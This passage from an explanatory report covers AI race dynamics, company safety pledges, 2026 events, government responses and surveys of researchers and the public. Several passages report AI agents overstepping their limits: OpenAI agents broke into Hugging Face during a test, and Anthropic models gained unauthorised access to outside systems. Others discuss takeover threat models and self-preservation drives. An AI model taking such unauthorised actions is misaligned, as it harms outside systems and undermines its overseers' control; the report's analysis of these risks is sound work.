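Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. In return it accepts a greater risk of disaster, but only in the cases where it wins, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

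s = µ/(en),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more.

More rivals raise the danger. Cutting a corner increases a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams (n) compete, but with more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with µ = 2 and e = 1.

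| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it lets teams work out when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by skimping on safety. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but if the second team is close behind, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Its level of safety is then its lead divided by e.

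In some cases, adding teams makes disaster less likely. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak and desperate team. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Less enmity always lowers the risk. With five ignorant teams, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the 60% in the table to 20%.

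The model leaves out courts, customers and regulators, and it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Its warning concerns information about capabilities, so it isn't an argument against making companies disclose their safety practices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people respond to a race as the model assumes.

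*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the externality and the race together, using three companies. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If the companies chose one pace together, they would accept another month's delay whenever it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025, which is about a quarter of a percentage point when risks are small. A racing company would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, mostly because of competition for the prize.

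In Gan's baseline, the racing companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut research from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%. If the baseline chance is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to just under 4%.

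These results aren't evidence that companies race this hard, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their computing into research. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, the same one used in Gan's earlier model of computing. If there is a race, the model is useful for comparing remedies. In the model, forcing every company to raise safety's share of computing from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies also speed up.

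Gan's most surprising result is that companies would slow to the common pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals makes things worse, because the teams in their model learn only who is ahead, while Gan's companies share the discoveries themselves. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and whatever they publish also reaches rivals abroad.

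### Reasons for a company to be careful

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. In the testing example, if courts made the company pay 20% of the damage instead of 1%, the delay would be worth $2 billion to it, and it would run the tests. But 20% of $10 trillion in damage is $2 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth when it sold shares to the public, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Liability should therefore work better against accidents a company can survive and pay for than against the largest disasters.

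Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that President Trump and others cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough without regulation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

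Concern for reputation can deter a company from carelessness if customers are likely to find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety precautions moves faster, but with some probability people find out and it earns nothing. Suppose ignoring precautions doubles a team's speed. Against a careful rival, it then gets two thirds of the market instead of half if it isn't exposed. Leaving aside the direct cost of precautions, the careless team earns more on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Outside auditors can therefore improve conduct just by making exposure more likely. But customers can punish a company only for carelessness that comes to light before a catastrophe.

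Staff also restrain AI companies, because the companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and counts the spread of published safety methods to rivals as one of its benefits, although according to the externality argument that spread is a reason not to invest.

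Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but has doubts about the strategy. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of why people join. More importantly, Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals towards faster development as well as better practices. That exchange is worthwhile only if the practices would be good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks they are far from it.

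### Pledges and releases

If the race argument is right, we should expect companies to adopt safety measures that barely slow them down, drop burdensome promises that bind only themselves, and ask for rules that bind everyone. Much of what they have done fits this prediction.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on how to control superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share. OpenAI continued to do safety research elsewhere in the company.

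Anthropic's first safety policy, also from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. In Gan's model, companies likewise abandon a voluntary pledge, since each gains by speeding up again.

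The danger became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists other cases, including an incident at Meta and four in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times later reported that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the models' first attacks on outside systems, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

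By September, the companies' own leaders were asking for a slower pace. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and he feared that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed.

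Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which by itself would slow development little. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so companies have a real reason not to arrange a slowdown among themselves, though they can also use the law as a convenient excuse.

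Companies kept releasing AI models and products. On 29 September, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A few days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

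The chief executives' agreement in September did not stop companies from releasing new models in rapid succession. These releases don't prove that the companies were reckless, since METR's best guess was that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to improve later ones. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These are the autumn's clearest cases of a company changing its development schedule for safety without a rule requiring it.

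Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models follow once AI is improving itself. The waits would then total 84 days, whereas Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's baseline, a month's delay by all three companies lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Two weeks at one company would achieve less, particularly as its researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time.

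Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic accepted alone. One would expect such a gap from a company that wants everyone to slow down but fears going first. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its shorter wait, but one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

### Resignations, dismissals and an open break

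Pressure from staff evidently has some effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown a few days later. More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the American government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The timing suggests that Coxon's departure mattered, but Amodei gave the July break-in and the speed of recent progress as his reasons, and these could have led him to write the essay anyway.

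Staff can restrain a company only if they can object without losing their jobs. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press's report on the dispute, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job.

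Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what information the researchers shared. A company may have good reasons to control its secrets, some of which could be dangerous if leaked. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the firings weakened a check on OpenAI, whatever the reason for them.

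Anthropic lost much of its support among people who work on AI safety. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the pause commitments it had dropped. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Max Tegmark, one of the four scientists who made the 2014 complaint, also signed. On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

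In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson responded to such criticism by saying that the company had tried to show that careful development can succeed commercially and remained true to that vision. Amodei answers more fully in his second essay, where he argues that pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He and the critics agree that Anthropic is helping to drive the race, but they disagree about what its rivals would do if it stopped, which nobody can observe.

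### What governments did

A government bears more of the loss than any company does. Although the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, Shulman and Thornley calculated that protecting Americans alone would justify a sizeable programme. But governments are racing too. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" For the same reasons as companies, governments will probably pay for research and testing more readily than they will slow their own industries.

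At the first summit on advanced AI, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the technology could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. This promise and most of the institutes' testing were voluntary. At the Paris summit in 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the final declaration.

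The institutes have lasted and gave governments technical staff they had lacked, but American rules were less durable. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order by the following October, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

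Two laws bind the companies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with possible fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the delay in the testing example would cost, so the law relies mostly on publicity to influence companies. Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI.

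Trump's tone on AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. He called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord isn't legally binding and sets no penalties. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It may still improve safety if the auditors are good, because carelessness is then more likely to be discovered.

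On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, he told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had moved from denying the danger to conceding part of it, but by early December he had not backed a rule that would force a company to change or delay a model.

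Talks with China produced one practical measure, a channel through which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. The United States announced it, along with a regular dialogue on AI, after a summit in September. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

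Chinese officials have also begun to describe the danger more openly. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation. The essay isn't binding, but it weakens the common American argument that restraint is pointless because China's leaders don't take the risk seriously.

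A lawsuit by California could change companies' incentives sooner than any of these statements. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The damage was small, so any payment might be too. But a ruling that a company is responsible for what its agents do during a test would make every AI company expect to bear a larger share of future harm.

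Two weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. An agreement among those countries could provide the common rule that Gan's model favours if it limited the pace of development and governments enforced it. Burnham has so far proposed neither a limit nor enforcement. He has also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September, so his plan may delay binding rules there.

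## What AI researchers say in surveys

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. No government has yet imposed such restraint. A researcher can want a slower pace without expecting a catastrophe or wanting more money for safety, so those two questions need their own evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys on both.

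### Three rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

| Round | People who answered | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Want society to give safety research higher priority |
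|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

Nearly all the growth in support for safety research came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The median estimate of the danger did not change, so researchers evidently revised their priorities for some other reason.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The researchers often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to see how much the wording mattered. The most direct version asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before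 and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The choice between them greatly affects a cost-benefit calculation. At $10 million a life, removing one hundredth of the risk is worth $5,000 to each person if the risk is 5% (the median), and $16,200 if it is 16.2% (the mean). Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but suspecting that many of the highest answers were careless is a reason to prefer the median.

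In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

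Grace and colleagues also asked about the explosive transition that the 2014 op-ed had called possible. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

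*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a short survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, just before the op-ed. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of machines that match people, and put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers. The Week reported that most AI researchers at the time considered such fears premature. The survey result is compatible with that report, because a person can expect a danger and still think it is too early to work on it.

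### Who answered, and what the wording did

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias from traits such as where people studied less likely, but they couldn't test whether people who fear extinction were more likely to reply.

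Self-selection can matter this much. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the extinction question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The people surveyed before the 2026 summit on existential risk, most of whom work on such risks, gave a median of 25%.

Non-response could distort the 2023 figures. If everyone who didn't reply would have put the chance of extinction at zero, the median would be zero, but the mean across all 20,000 would still be a little over 2%, about twice the risk in Jones's baseline. Even under this extreme assumption, the risk is large enough to justify some research, provided the research has some effect and the respondents' guesses deserve weight.

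The wording of the questions drew more criticism than the response rate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the wording also lowered the response rate among sceptics.

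There is direct evidence that wording affected the answers. In 2023, one group answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable. Describing how the disaster would happen presumably made it easier to imagine.

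Forecasts of dates were even less stable. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. Even for the question about tasks, people given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date 34 years away, while people given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

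These guesses reached a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. Shendruk objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it.

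Shendruk is right that Hubinger did not measure his 10%, but the survey respondents did not measure their 5% either. Individual experts differ widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Groups differ less. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. That is close to the researchers' median, although the Metaculus question has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment. The agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because forecasters read the researchers' surveys and may have adjusted their forecasts towards them.

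### The one thing that worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. One question, which people answered in their own words, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk, making it the 16th most common category.

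| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| People losing agency or meaning | 1.0% |

The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. For example, one person wrote that human-level AI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team counted under general safety. Adding up the last five rows gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could belong to as many as three categories and some of these people had milder problems in mind. The answers about malicious use might also include catastrophes, such as an engineered virus. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential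 threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

The survey also has a worse non-response problem than the survey it criticises. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final data were 4.3% of those the team emailed. The team offered no payment. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are weak evidence of what staff at frontier companies think.

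Still, the gap between the two surveys is too large to blame on sampling alone. The results are compatible, though, because one person could give both sets of answers. Suppose a computer scientist who studies medical images thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity. She also thinks it nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters at her country's next election, which worries her most. She wants society to give safety research higher priority because a 5% chance of losing everyone is enormous and few people work on it. She would fit the median in the AI Impacts survey, join the 70% who want more safety research, and be counted under misinformation in the London survey. Homeowners similarly insure against fire, although few would name it as their greatest worry.

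Because respondents could name only one worry, the results also leave out their second choices. If every respondent had ranked extinction second, its share would have been zero.

AI Impacts' broad definition of safety research also helps to reconcile the results. It asked about research aimed at minimising the risks of AI in general, and more than half of its 2023 respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some of the 70% may have wanted more research on these risks. The figure is therefore good evidence that researchers want more work on making AI safe, but weaker evidence that they want more work on preventing extinction.

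The London result shows that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first, even a year after it made front-page news. The field as a whole doesn't regard it as the main problem with AI, or didn't in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues also recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. That doesn't follow from a ranking of worries, since a danger may be neglected because few people put it first.

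The team found 165,226 authors of AI papers from 2020 to early 2024. If its respondents were typical of them, 3.4%, or about 5,600 people, worried about existential risk more than anything else. That is about five times the number of people found working on AI safety in the September 2025 count. Many of the authors were students or specialists in other fields, and the 2025 count missed some people. Even so, a lack of jobs, funding and training seems a more likely reason for the field's small size than a shortage of worried researchers.

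In London's survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. But only 29% favoured developing AI as quickly as possible, while four in ten opposed it (Tech Brew, 2025). About two thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Among those who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% worried about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of other researchers. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want fast development. Believing that advanced AI is coming seems to make people take both the dangers and the benefits more seriously.

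### Whether knowledge leads to concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in AI, most of whom had published papers at one large conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the replies came from academic researchers, a sixth from people in industry and a tenth from safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge.

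The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The first group wanted human-level AI sooner than the second did.

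These are only tendencies, and many people hold a mixture of the two views. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but often reads that it is 50% could reasonably hold both opinions.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being turned off. Many arguments that advanced AI would resist control rely on this theory, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well. The share who knew no more than the name was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems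 more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

This gap looks less alarming given that, in the same test, about 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% with Markov random fields, an older statistical tool. AI is a large field, and its members often don't know one another's vocabulary. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, one of the main predictions of instrumental convergence.

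Respondents familiar with safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching AI researchers the arguments would be an easy way to recruit support.

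The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and in many cases chose that work because they were already worried. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the safety researchers could have produced much of the difference.

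Field also ran a small experiment to test the direction of causation more directly. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but their opinions barely changed after any of the passages, and the small shift towards concern could have been due to chance.

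The experiment can't rule out that deeper knowledge changes minds, because participants read for a few minutes rather than studying for months, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. But it doesn't support the hope that sceptical experts simply haven't heard the case. It seems more likely that worried people seek out the literature and then find more reasons to worry in it. Sceptics who read the same papers as carefully might come away with better objections.

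### Experts who speak in public

Prominent researchers now voice concern publicly, though their views may differ from the average researcher's. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called reducing this risk "a global priority" and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might make it easier.

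Only one of the four scientists who complained in 2014 worked on AI, but after the 2023 statement nobody could plausibly claim that leading AI researchers dismissed the risk. The statement is still poor evidence about the typical researcher, because a list of signatures does not show how many people declined to sign. It also committed the signatories to nothing, and the executives among them went on to run the race described in the last section.

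*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that AI workers sent to the American government that summer, was more specific. Its 1,171 signatories are employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the problem that Gan's model of racing companies describes. The signatories are a minority of the industry, but they know more than almost anyone about how fast the work is going.

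### Whether researchers are the right people to ask about spending

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape how AI develops. The respondents have even less expertise in how much society should spend. AI researchers have relevant knowledge about one input to Jones's calculation, the chance of a catastrophe, though much of the danger depends on companies, armies and governments. They know no more than anyone else about another input, the value of preventing a catastrophe.

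Surveys of AI researchers are probably most useful for judging what safety spending would achieve. A researcher who has tried to detect deception in a model can judge whether $10 million would help, as the 53 specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey did. It is harder to judge how much any resulting progress would lower the chance of a disaster.

The 70% who want society to give safety research higher priority were also answering an easy question, because it didn't specify how much to spend or what society would have to give up. A structural engineer can tell a city how likely a bridge is to fail and what strengthening it would cost. But if the city asks her only whether bridges deserve more attention, her yes won't help it decide whether to spend money on the bridge or a hospital.

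Researchers may also have a financial stake in the answer, since some would receive the extra money and others own shares in companies that stricter safety rules could hurt. Neither group is likely to dominate a sample of thousands of conference authors. In Field's much smaller sample, only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so few of them thought it conflicted with their own work.

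The answer is also out of date. The 2023 respondents wanted safety to have more priority than it had in October 2023, and grantmakers expect to give far more in 2026 than they did then. Some of the 70% might now be satisfied, while others might want far more than they did then, having watched AI agents break into another company's systems. To find out, surveyors would have to tell researchers what the field now spends and ask what they would cut to pay for more.

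## What the public says in polls

The public knows no more than AI researchers about how much society should spend on AI safety, but it bears the risk and would pay much of the cost. Pollsters have mostly asked people how worried they are about AI. When they ask how AI compares with other problems, the results are very different.

### Concern since 2023

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and 36% at the end of 2024 according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern fell while AI systems were improving quickly, and after leading researchers and executives had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Either their warnings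 had little effect on the public, or the effect wore off within about 18 months.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump's opposition to regulating AI may have contributed, since people often form opinions on unfamiliar subjects by following politicians they trust and opposing those they distrust, but these figures can't separate its effect from other causes.

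The partisan gap in concern about AI varies with the question asked. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covers every kind of risk, including environmental damage, on which the parties differ anyway. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. In its statistical model, politics, sex and similar traits together explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so they are poor predictors of how worried a person is.

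### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Trump. Another 22% of all respondents thought the risk was very small or non-existent. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

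CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

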